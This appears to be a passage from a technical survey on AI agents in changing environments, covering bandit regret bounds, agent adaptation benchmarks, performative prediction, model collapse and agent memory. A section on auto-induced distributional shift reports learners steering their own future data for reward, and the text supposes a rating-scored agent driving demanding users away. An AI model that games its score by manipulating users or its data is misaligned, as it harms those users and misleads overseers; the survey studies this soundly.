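An agent can reduce the harm by leaving the irreversible step until last, for example by booking the seat before telling anyone about it. It can hold outgoing messages for a few minutes so that there is time to cancel them, although the information will then be older when it arrives. It can also include the time of an observation, as in "seat 14C was free at 10:01", which stays true even if someone then takes the seat. These precautions help only with facts the agent knows it is relying on, so checking a version number on the seat will not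 show that the traveller's meeting has moved to Thursday.

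## Rules and tools that change over time

An agent can check that a seat is still free just before booking it, but it also relies on knowing how the airline's website works, and that knowledge can go out of date too. In a non-stationary environment, the rules change over time as well as the state. In the formal model, this means that the transition probabilities T, observation probabilities O or rewards R depend on when the agent acts.

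When a stranger buys seat 14C, only the state changes. The agent's model already allows for sales, and the agent can detect this one by reloading the page. Checking the seat again does not reveal a change in the transition function T, the observation function O or the reward function R. T changes if the airline starts refusing bookings within two hours of departure, because the same action now fails where it used to succeed. O changes if the website begins serving saved pages, which makes the word "available" weaker evidence that the seat is free. R changes if the cancellation fee doubles.

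Whether something counts as a rule or as part of the state depends partly on the modeller. A modeller could add "the two-hour limit is in force" to the state, with some probability of switching on, and the rules would then stay fixed. *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (2020) does this for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. A hidden state determines the rewards and evolves by a fixed rule. *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits* (2024) points out that such a bandit is still non-stationary, because its rewards depend on a changing state.

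Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, show that the usual definition, a reward distribution that changes over time, can classify the same bandit as both stationary and non-stationary. For example, a bandit might have one option that pays 1 with probability 0.8 in every round, and another for which a fair coin flipped before each round fixes the payout at 1 or 0. The second option's distribution appears to change constantly, yet no player could distinguish it from an option that always pays 1 with probability 0.5. The paper proposes a definition that always puts two bandits in the same class if they give an agent indistinguishable experiences.

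In practice, the agent's model needs to be able to represent the change. Adding a rule to the state helps only if someone foresaw that rule. An agent whose model doesn't include the possibility of a two-hour limit may mistake a refusal caused by that limit for a glitch and keep trying.

### Drift, breaks and recurring patterns

Rules can change gradually, as when fares on a route rise with the price of fuel, or suddenly, as when an airline replaces its booking interface overnight. Earlier rules can also return, as when a summer timetable comes back each year.

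An agent should use its memory differently for each pattern. Under drift, it should give recent experience more weight than old experience. After a break, it should discard whatever the break made false. With a recurring pattern, it should keep old records, because records from last summer may be a better guide to this summer than those from last month.

The three look alike at first. Suppose single fares vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 euros, and the average suddenly jumps by 20 euros. If the agent knows the old average well, four new readings are enough to detect the jump, since their mean has a standard error of 5 euros. A jump of 5 euros would take 64 readings to detect as clearly.

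### How much to remember

Suppose an agent estimates the current average fare from its last w readings. Each reading contains random noise with standard deviation σ, and the true average rises by δ between readings. Averaging reduces the variance from noise to σ²/w. But the readings are about w/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind the truth by about δw/2. The expected squared error is therefore about

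σ²/w + (δw/2)²

A longer window reduces the noise but increases the lag. The error is smallest where its derivative, −σ²/w² + δ²w/2, equals zero, which gives

w = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3)

With σ at 10 euros and δ at 0.1, the best window is about 27 readings and the squared error is about 5.5, or a typical error of 2.4 euros. If the fare rises ten times as fast, the best window shrinks to about 6 readings and the squared error rises to about 26, or a typical error of 5.1 euros.

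Including readings beyond a certain age makes the estimate worse. Even with the slower drift, the average of the last 1,000 readings would be about 50 euros too low, while the latest reading alone is typically off by only 10. Misjudging the speed of change also increases the error. Using the 27-reading window for the faster drift gives a squared error of 186, seven times the minimum, while using the 6-reading window for the slower drift gives 17, three times the minimum. At least in this example, an agent that doesn't know how fast things are changing should lean towards a shorter window.

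Even the best window leaves a squared error of about 1.2 × (σ²δ)^(2/3), which grows with the speed of change. An agent that knew the drift was steady could do better by fitting a line to the readings. But real fares change direction, so the agent would have to choose how many readings to fit.

### A limit on what any learner can achieve

A similar limit holds for choosing as well as estimating. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) compares a learner with an ideal player who always knows which option currently has the highest average reward. The learner's dynamic regret is the ideal player's total expected reward minus the learner's. The paper measures how much the environment changes by adding up the largest change in any option's average reward from each round to the next. The variation budget V is an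 upper limit on that sum.

For K options and N rounds, they proved that no method can guarantee a regret below the order of

(KV)^(1/3) × N^(2/3)

They also gave a method that achieves this order, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the number of options. It runs a standard bandit algorithm and periodically erases everything the algorithm has learned. With two options and 10,000 rounds, it restarts about every 250 rounds if the budget is 3, and about every 54 rounds if the budget is 30.

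The result assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the budget lies between 1/K and N/K, and that the budget is known in advance, because the restart interval depends on it. It also assumes that how average rewards change over time does not depend on the agent's choices, so it does not cover changes that the agent causes or that other learners make in response to it.

Dividing by N gives a loss per round of the order of (KV/N)^(1/3), which grows with the cube root of the variation per round. The typical error of the fare estimate likewise grows with the cube root of δ. The loss per round shrinks towards zero if the total variation V stays fixed as the number of rounds N grows. But if the environment keeps changing at the same speed, V grows in proportion to N and the loss per round never disappears, however long the agent learns.

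Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, showed that periodic resets, a sliding window and gradual discounting of old rewards can all achieve the best possible order of regret. When the budget for change in the rewards is unknown, *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) uses a second bandit algorithm to choose the window length.

*A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) counts only how often the best option changes. If it changes S times, their method keeps regret to about √(KN(S+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors, without knowing S in advance. For example, if every airline raises its fares by the same amount each week, V keeps growing, but S stays at zero because the cheapest airline stays the cheapest.

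Liu and colleagues object that dynamic regret can make a perfect agent look bad. In their coin example, a player who could see the coin would earn 0.9 per round on average, while a real agent can earn at most 0.8. The best real agent's regret therefore grows by an average of 0.1 per round, even though it has nothing left to learn. A large dynamic regret can reflect either a difficult environment or a poor agent.

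### Lessons that no longer fit

Language-model agents usually store experience as text, so they have no window length to adjust. In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave an agent simulated office tasks on two days. The task types stayed the same, but details such as names and figures changed. After the first day, the agent received feedback and wrote down lessons for the second. With GPT-4o, the agent's score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. It fell from 0.61 to 0.50 on easy tasks and rose slightly, from 0.20 to 0.24, on hard ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that the lessons covered steps the agent had missed on the first day, but that it failed at different steps on the second. This is weak evidence about the lessons' effect, because the study didn't compare second-day runs with and without them, and the second day's details may have been harder.

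*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful control because it keeps the rules fixed and changes only the surface. Agents play text games with hidden rules over several attempts, and in half of the games the characters, objects or layout differ each time. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the same game repeated exactly, but by only 2.2 when its surface changed. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5 points respectively, and Qwen 3.8 Max learned slightly faster with the changes. Some agents had remembered what worked but not why, and kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed.

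Agents also drew rules from too little evidence. In a gem-making game, one agent failed with a single combination of ingredients and then wrote itself a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. Keeping the full record of past attempts makes such a rule easier to revise. With Kimi K3, keeping the full record beat four methods that condense experience into lessons or workflows, but with Claude Opus 5, two of those methods reached higher peak scores.

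### How real tools change

Much of an agent's environment is software that other people maintain. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this software changes by studying servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside software. They checked a large collection of remote servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 percent. They also examined 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1 percent.

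To measure how these changes affect agents, the researchers wrote 201 tasks for 123 working servers and had a language model revise the servers' code to imitate the kinds of change they had observed. The revisions included adding tools, changing parameters and rewriting descriptions, and were supposed to preserve the original functions. Another model scored the agents from 1 to 10.

| Model | Original tools | After 3 revisions | After 5 revisions |
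|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |

GPT-5.4 lost 13.7 percent of its score and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 14.4 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only about 5 percent. Adding tools lowered scores the most, while removing them had little effect.

Most of the added errors were in planning and in interpreting tool output. Both kinds rose by about 35 percent, while wrong tool choices and malformed calls barely increased. The study didn't measure whether the agents noticed the changes. In one task, an agent had to find train tickets from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, it searched by city and found all the trains. The tool's revised description mentioned looking up station codes, so the agent looked them up, searched between just two stations, and missed the trains between other stations.

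However, these agents had no outdated experience of the tools, because they read the current descriptions at the start of each task. The drop could therefore mean that the revised tools were harder to use or suited the tasks less well. GPT-5.4 scored 6.63 with real older versions of the tools and 7.56 with the current ones, which also suggests that the difference came from the tools themselves. The study is strong evidence that tools change quickly, but weaker evidence about how well agents adapt when something they have learned stops being true.

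### When a familiar strategy stops working

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested adaptation more directly, using agents that type commands into a computer terminal. They took runs in which GPT-5.5 had succeeded, identified an assumption behind each success and made it false. For example, if a run had saved its output in a certain folder, they might make that folder read-only. The instructions and the test for success stayed the same. They kept an altered task only if the original solution now failed, an adapted solution worked, and GPT-5.5 could still solve it at least once.

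This produced 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from three collections. Across seven models, the average success rate fell from 84.1 percent on the original tasks to 53.4 percent on the altered ones in one collection, from 63.6 to 37.6 percent in another, and from 56.2 to 39.8 percent in the third. Success on the original tasks poorly predicted success on the altered ones. In the easiest collection, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 94.5 percent of the original tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 89.4 percent, but on the altered tasks GPT-5.4-mini's rate was 61.9 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's was 74.2 percent.

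A language model then labelled how far the agent got in dealing with the change in each run. The table shows the results for two of the agents on the altered tasks from the easiest collection.

| Share of runs that… | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| diagnosed its cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

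Each agent failed to recognise the change in about a fifth of runs. These runs account for most of GPT-5.5's failures, because it nearly always dealt with a change once it noticed it. In another 33 percent of runs, Grok-4.20 recognised the change but did not revise its strategy, and in a further 12 percent it revised its strategy but failed to carry out the new one. Some of those last failures may have been unrelated to the change, since Grok-4.20 also failed 28 percent of the original tasks. In general, the weaker agents more often repeated approaches that had already failed.

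Telling the agents exactly what had changed, without saying how to respond, recovered 72 percent of the lost performance on average. The rest of the loss came from tasks that were harder even for agents that knew about the change.

These results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary software update because the researchers selected changes that would break a successful strategy. They also kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve, which gave that model an advantage. The changes came before each run began, so the outdated experience came from the models' training.

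### Plans that fail midway

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 227 tasks in simulated settings such as travel and logistics, each with a hidden trigger that changes the environment during the run and disrupts the obvious plan. Some triggers change the state, for instance by moving a reserved vehicle to another depot. Others change the rules, as when new customs regulations close a border route. In 30 of the tasks, the change makes the goal impossible, and the correct response is to tell the user so. Gaia2's Adaptability split also changes the environment midway, but it announces many of the changes in notifications.

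Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, 35.4 percent, followed by GPT-5.4 with 34.5 percent. On the hardest solvable tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 23.7 percent and GPT-5.4 completed 24.3 percent. Hui and colleagues also tested four of the models with the triggers removed. Scores were higher, and the ranking changed. The models date from early 2026, so the scores may understate what current agents can do.

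Failures occurred at every stage. Some agents kept following the old plan, for example by retrying a blocked route without checking the state again. Others saw that something was wrong but misread the cause, treating a regulatory ban as a technical fault. Others found a reasonable new plan but didn't check that it had worked. In one run, an agent reallocated supplies correctly but stopped while part of the demand remained unmet. The study calls following the old plan a dominant failure but gives no counts, so the share of each kind of failure is unclear.

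### Drift and noise in a grid game

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines several kinds of uncertainty in one game. An agent on a grid must collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the 25 cells around it, and it sees up to a fifth of those incorrectly. Every 25 steps, the environment can switch to a mode in which moves fail more often or use more energy. Every 50 steps, the game may move the agent to another part of the grid. After 100 steps, the agent's own abilities change. For example, its movements may become less reliable, or looking around may use more energy.

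The table shows the percentage of games won, out of 50 for each grid size.

| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that the models' ranking is unstable. But with 50 games, a score of 40 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, so much of the reordering among the top four could be chance.

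The agents didn't have to detect the shifts, because the game announced each one in its log, though not what had changed. They more likely failed to revise their behaviour. The four stronger models did most of their paid information-gathering in the first few steps and then almost stopped, so they rarely checked how the new conditions worked. This is an inference, because the study doesn't label individual failures. The study also shows little about the change in the agent's own abilities at step 100, because the games these four models won lasted only 23 to 85 steps on average and most were probably over by then.

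Tests of one disturbance at a time gave odd results. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the environment moved it every 10 steps, perhaps because this let it explore the grid without using its own steps. But each result is based on only five games.

### Training on varied environments

Agents may adapt poorly because they have mostly trained in environments that stay the same. Singh and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on terminal tasks. Training on 8,000 ordinary tasks raised its success rate from 36.3 to 56.9 percent on original tasks but only from 7.1 to 11.1 percent on altered ones. When they replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions of the other half, success rose to 29.5 percent on new altered tasks and 59.8 percent on original ones. Having the model also state the purpose of each action, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, raised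 these rates to 37.9 and 64.3 percent.

The amount of training data stayed the same, so this is good evidence that variety helps. But the same system generated the changes for training and testing, so the model may have learned that system's typical changes. On a harder collection of tasks, success with altered versions rose only from 2.7 to 5.0 percent.

Hui and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks like those in STT-Arena, and its score rose from 10.6 to 27.2 percent, about level with the much larger GLM-5.1. Over two fifths of the gain came from the impossible tasks, where the model's success rate rose from 10 to 64 percent. On solvable tasks, it improved by 10 to 11 percentage points at every difficulty level. The comparison is with the same model before this training, so it doesn't separate the benefit of changing environments from that of extra practice with tools.

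An agent can be trained to suspect a change sooner and to investigate it instead of retrying, but it still needs fresh observations after every change to learn the new rule. These observations can come too late, as when an agent learns of a new cancellation fee only by cancelling a flight and paying it.

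## Decisions that change the data they rest on

A model can influence the data it later learns from. Suppose a travel site forecasts how much the fare on a route will rise over the coming week. Travellers who see a forecast of a large rise buy at once, the seats fill up, and the airline's pricing program raises the fare further. The site then retrains its model on fares that its own forecast helped to raise. This is a feedback loop, in which an agent's output changes what it later observes, which in turn changes its later output. The forecast is also performative, meaning that using it changes the outcome it predicts.

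Suppose the weekly rise averages 10 + εθ euros, where θ is the latest forecast and ε is the strength of the response to it. The site retrains by setting its next forecast to the average rise it just observed. If ε is 0.5 and the first forecast is 0, retraining gives forecasts of 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, which converge to 20. Each retraining halves the distance to 20, so the eighth brings the forecast within 10 cents of it. If ε is 1.2 and the first forecast is again 0, the next forecasts are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing without limit.

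The response can also be negative, as when a forecast of long queues at the airport leads some travellers to come at another time. With ε at −0.5, the forecasts run 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settle near 6.7, but at −1.2 their swings keep growing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples of both negative and positive responses. A patient whom a model rates as likely to return to hospital may get extra care that prevents the return, while one rated as likely to die may lose life-saving treatment and die as a result.

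### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, built the standard theory of these loops around a distribution map, D(θ). For each setting θ of a model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data it causes:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z follows D(θ)

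ℓ is the loss on a data point Z, such as the squared error of a forecast. In ordinary machine learning, the distribution of Z stays fixed while θ varies, but here changing θ changes both the predictions and the data.

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it causes, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that the model itself would cause. In the fare example, a forecast of 20 is stable. It is also optimal if the spread of fares around their average is the same for every forecast.

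Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal models can differ. A visible feature X is either +1 or −1, the model forecasts a chance of heads of ½ + θX, and the true chance is ½ + μX + εθX. Under squared error, the stable θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε). The table gives the results for μ = 0.2, ε = 0.25 and a coin with X = +1.

| Model | θ | Forecast chance of heads | True chance of heads | Expected squared error |
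|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.170 |

The optimal model's forecast is 0.1 too high, but it pushes the coin towards heads, which makes each toss easier to predict. Retraining would undo this by lowering the forecast to 0.80, then 0.775, and so on down to the stable value. In a review whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, which here means matching the forecast to the coin, from steering, which means moving the coin.

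Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability can be checked on the data from one deployed model, while optimality requires a comparison with what every other model would have caused. Neither property guarantees a good result for the people concerned. If doctors withdraw treatment from every patient a model predicts will die, its forecasts come true and its performative risk is low.

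### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The three quantities are:

- Sensitivity, ε, which limits how far the data move when the model changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) must be at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
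- Strong convexity, γ, which means that the loss curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2. The loss then has one clear minimum, and a small change in the data moves it only slightly.
- Smoothness, β, which means that the slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For fares with a loss of half the squared error, γ and β both equal 1, so retraining is guaranteed to converge if ε < 1, which is true in the 0.5 case but not the 1.2 case. The proof assumes retraining on the whole distribution, and small samples add noise.

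Retraining can fail if any of these assumptions is false. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. With each retraining, the forecast then switches between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable forecast exists. Real decisions often have such thresholds. For example, a school may give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off.

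*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) finds the same limit of γ/β for learners that adjust a model in small steps instead of refitting it. It also separates updating a model from deploying it, since only deployment changes the data. In its experiments, deploying after every data point generally worked better when deployment had a weak effect on the data, and collecting more data between deployments worked better when the effect was strong.

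Requiring the loss to be strongly convex in a model's parameters rules out most neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this requirement by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions and not to its parameters, which is also more realistic. The loss then needs to be strongly convex only in the prediction, as squared error is, but the paper needs a stricter limit on how the data may shift.

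*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that online learners, which update after each new data point, approach stability without any conditions on D(θ) if their regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. Regret here is the learner's total loss minus the loss that the best single model would have had on the same data, which differs from the dynamic regret used for changing bandits. More exactly, choosing at random among the T models the learner has produced gives a mixture that no single model could beat, on the data the mixture causes, by more than the regret divided by T.

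In the threshold example, the learner can forecast the average of all outcomes so far instead of fitting only the latest one. Starting from 0, its forecasts are then 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on. They converge to one half, which in this example is also the optimal forecast.

A stable forecast can also be the worst possible one, as Farina and Perdomo acknowledge. Suppose the forecast θ of a fare change lies between −1 and 1. The change averages zero whatever the forecast, but its variance is 4 − 2θ². Retraining always returns the average, so the stable forecast is 0, with an expected squared error of 4. This is the worst forecast, while a forecast of 1 or −1 would have an error of 3 (1 from missing the average and 2 from the variance). Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and the data respond only weakly. The 2026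 result also covers strong responses, for which that guarantee doesn't hold.

### Telling a model's effect from outside drift

Performative changes usually occur alongside exogenous ones. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data in round t as a mixture,

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t

where P_t is a distribution that the model doesn't affect and α_t is its share. The stable model now moves as P_t changes. Retraining follows it if ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest share in any round, and its excess loss grows with the total distance the stable model travels.

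Forecasts that would otherwise grow without limit can settle if some of the data is unaffected by them. Suppose that ε = 1.2, but half of the site's routes ignore its forecasts and rise by 10 euros a week. The overall average is then 10 + 0.6θ, and the forecasts settle at 25. However, the loop also increases the error caused by drift. If outside forces raise the overall average by 1 euro each week, a site whose forecasts had no effect would always be 1 euro too low, because it uses last week's figure. With the loop, it ends up 2.5 euros too low.

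Changes caused by the forecast and changes caused by outside demand can leave identical logs. Average rises of 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 euros fit the loop with ε = 0.5, but they would fit just as well if seasonal demand had raised fares by the same amounts regardless of what the site published. The loop is even harder to detect once it has settled, because the average rise stays at 20 euros and the log shows no drift, although the forecast still causes half of the rise.

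Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that recording forecasts is not enough to determine how they affect outcomes. If a site always forecasts 2x from some feature x, and the outcome averages 3x, the forecast may have no effect, or the outcome may average x plus the forecast. No amount of such data can distinguish these cases, because the forecast never varies while x stays the same.

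Randomising the forecast lets the site measure how much the forecast itself changes fares. The site could add 5 euros to its forecast on 100 randomly chosen routes and subtract 5 on another 100. If ε is 0.5, fares in the first group will rise by 5 euros more on average. If fares have a standard deviation of 10 euros, the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 euros, so the effect would be easy to detect. The comparison assumes that a forecast for one route does not affect fares on another. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang also identify two situations in which ordinary logs can suffice, provided they include the forecasts. In one, forecasts come in discrete steps, and in the other, the model has far more parameters than it needs.

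*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for detecting such predictions in data streams. Regardless of the evidence, the method assigns one label to cases in some ranges of a feature and another label to the rest, then swaps the labels after a set number of cases. If predictions attract certain cases, as easy approval attracts loan applicants, those cases should become more common wherever the attractive label currently applies. A statistical test then compares the changes under correct and incorrect labels.

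On loan and water-quality records with an artificial performative effect added, the detector found all but the weakest effects almost every time. It failed on credit-card records, where only 0.172 percent of cases were fraud. It also raised false alarms in up to 20 percent of simulations with no performative effect, a high rate for a test set at the 1 percent level. One standard drift detector also found most of the performative changes but could not tell them apart from changes with outside causes. Another found none, because it works by detecting rising errors and these feedback loops made the predictions more accurate.

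The experiment requires deliberately wrong predictions, which limits where it can be used. A travel site might accept forecasts that are off by 5 euros, but a hospital could hardly give patients false risk scores.

### Learners that gain by steering

Retraining cannot find the exaggerated coin forecast, because it treats the latest data as given. Other ways of training can reward a model for changing its data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. They call an incentive to cause such a shift "present" if causing it would improve the algorithm's score, and "hidden" if the incentive is present but the algorithm would not learn to cause the shift.

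In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. If its guess for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other has no variance in the next round. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but can reduce later error by more. Learners almost never made these guesses under ordinary training. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The learners then often guessed above 0.5, because copies that had made their own future data easier to predict scored better and were kept, although the loss function had not changed.

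A second test gave similar results with a game in which cooperating loses half a point now and gains a whole point in the next round. The learners were meant to maximize only the present round's reward, so they should never have cooperated. With population-based training, they often did. Q-learning, a standard method that uses no population, also cooperated often in three of five runs. It repeated its actions so often that cooperation tended to coincide with the reward from earlier cooperation.

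The researchers also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in the topics it showed them, and used it less if those topics bored them. With population-based training, the recommender predicted clicks better but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more. Because the researchers built these effects into the simulation, the results are evidence about training methods but provide little evidence about real platforms.

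Their remedy was to rotate learners among copies of the environment, so that when one learner acts for later gain, the next learner gets the benefit. This brought the distorted behaviour close to normal levels in most versions of the two tests but did not work well in the recommender. In general, a performance measure does not determine whether a learner will steer, and changing the training method can bring out steering that did not appear in earlier tests.

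Agents that learn by reinforcement are normally designed to have an incentive to change their environment, since a task such as booking a seat changes it. It is difficult to reward only the intended changes. An agent scored by its users' ratings could raise its score by finding better flights, or by annoying demanding travellers until they leave and stop rating it.

### Training on a model's own output

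A language model may also learn from text that it or an earlier model wrote. In the extreme case, each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, so D(θ) is the model's own distribution. If training uses that whole distribution rather than a finite sample, every model is stable, because the best fit to a model's output is the model itself, and training therefore doesn't correct its errors.

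Suppose the first model estimates an average fare from 100 real fares that scatter by 10 euros, which gives a typical error of 1 euro. It then generates 100 fares, from which the next model makes its own estimate, and so on. Each generation adds an independent error of the same size, so the typical error after 100 generations is 10 euros. Rare cases can also vanish. An item with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from 1,000 samples, and a model that copies the observed frequencies will then never produce it again.

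Shumailov and colleagues found this kind of decline in practice (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, 2024). They trained each generation of a small language model on text produced by the previous one, and the model became worse at predicting real text and lost rare content. When they kept a tenth of the original data in each generation, the decline was much smaller.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers seldom throw old data away. In the fare example, suppose each generation trains on the original 100 fares and all the generated ones. The kth batch is 1/k of the data, so it adds 1/k² as much variance as the first. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, the total variance stays below about 1.64 times that of the first batch, and the typical error stays below 1.3 euros however many generations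 follow. They proved a bound with the same π²/6 factor for linear regression and found that keeping all the data also prevented collapse in language and image models.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different treatments of the old data. Keeping the original data protects well against collapse but not against exogenous change. Fares from 2020, for example, would keep a model anchored to 2020 prices.

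### From predictors to agents

The theory applies most directly to an agent if θ stands for its whole policy and Z for a trajectory. D(θ) is then the distribution of trajectories that the policy produces, and retraining the agent on its own logs is a case of performative prediction. If a booking agent learns from past runs to try one airline first, later logs will contain more bookings with that airline, and retraining on them may strengthen this tendency.

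The basic theory fits less well within a run because it has no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the environment responds to each model as if it were the first, whereas an agent's purchase is still there at the next step. Versions of the theory with memory let the data depend on earlier models as well, and Farina and Perdomo's result extends to them. But that result still compares a model's loss with the loss another model would have had on the data that actually occurred. This is a weak standard for an agent, whose main reason to act differently is to bring about a different state.

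An agent also receives less information than a forecaster. The travel site can compare any forecast with last week's fares, including forecasts it never made. An agent, like the player of a bandit problem, sees only the result of the action it took, so it has to explore.

Small changes in a policy can also have large effects, because an agent either books a seat or does not. This breaks the sensitivity condition, as the school's cut-off does. The assumption-free result allows such jumps, but it applies only to learners with a proven limit on their regret, which the usual methods of training large neural networks lack.

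Real-world evidence about these feedback loops is scarce, even for models that only make predictions. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a range of deployed models, so experiments rely on simulated responses. A feedback loop can also occur without retraining, because an agent with fixed parameters can read its own earlier output within a single run.

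## An agent's own output as its later input

Much of the text in an agent's prompt is text the agent wrote earlier, such as messages, notes and summaries. A mistake at step 3 can therefore still be in the prompt at step 40 or in next month's session, even though the model's weights never change.

An agent's earlier output can become its later input in three ways. It can stay in the context, which grows during the run. The agent can save it to a memory that it later retrieves and rewrites. Or the agent can revise a piece of work many times, starting each time from the version with the best score so far.

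### A guess counted as evidence

Suppose the flight-booking agent needs to know whether a fare includes a checked bag. An ambiguous web page raises its belief that it does from 0.5 to 0.6, and the agent saves the note "Fare includes a checked bag". Later it retrieves the note and treats it as a fresh statement from the airline, which would appear with probability 0.9 if the fare includes a bag and 0.3 if it doesn't. The belief becomes

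0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82

If the agent saves the conclusion again and reads it back in the same way, its belief rises to 0.93 and then to 0.98, although it has learned nothing since the first page.

The correct update compares the probability of the note if the fare includes a bag with its probability if the fare doesn't, given what the agent already knew. Having read the ambiguous page, the agent would have written the same note in either case, so the two probabilities are equal and the belief stays at 0.6.

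The mistake can change a decision. Suppose a bag costs 20 euros in advance and 75 at the airport. At a belief of 0.6, not paying in advance has an expected cost of 0.4 × 75 = 30 euros, so the agent should pay in advance. At 0.82, the expected cost appears to be less than 14 euros, so it doesn't.

The note is still useful when an agent starts a new session without the page. The agent begins at a probability of 0.5 and can justifiably return to 0.6 after reading the note. But the note has to include the probability and the page it came from, or the agent may find the same page again and count its evidence twice.

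An agent's note can also keep it from discovering that the note is wrong. *Belief Memory* gives the example of an agent that gets several timeouts from a service, saves "API X failed" and then avoids the service, so it never finds out whether the fault was temporary.

Some memory products automatically turn remarks into unqualified facts. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two of them, mem0 and LangMem, on constructed conversations that mentioned early on that a colleague, Alice, was an administrator. Her access had since been reduced in a session the agent never saw. Both products stored her administrator role as a current fact, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrongly granted 69 percent of 16 access requests with mem0 and 75 percent with LangMem.

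Kwon also gave five live models the same false claim in different wordings. "Alice's clearance is admin" led to wrongful access in 81 percent of requests, while "Alice is probably an admin" did so in 0 to 40 percent, depending on the model. Naming a source for the unhedged claim made little difference for most models. Removing the word "probably" from a note can therefore do more harm than removing its source.

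### Goals that drift as the context grows

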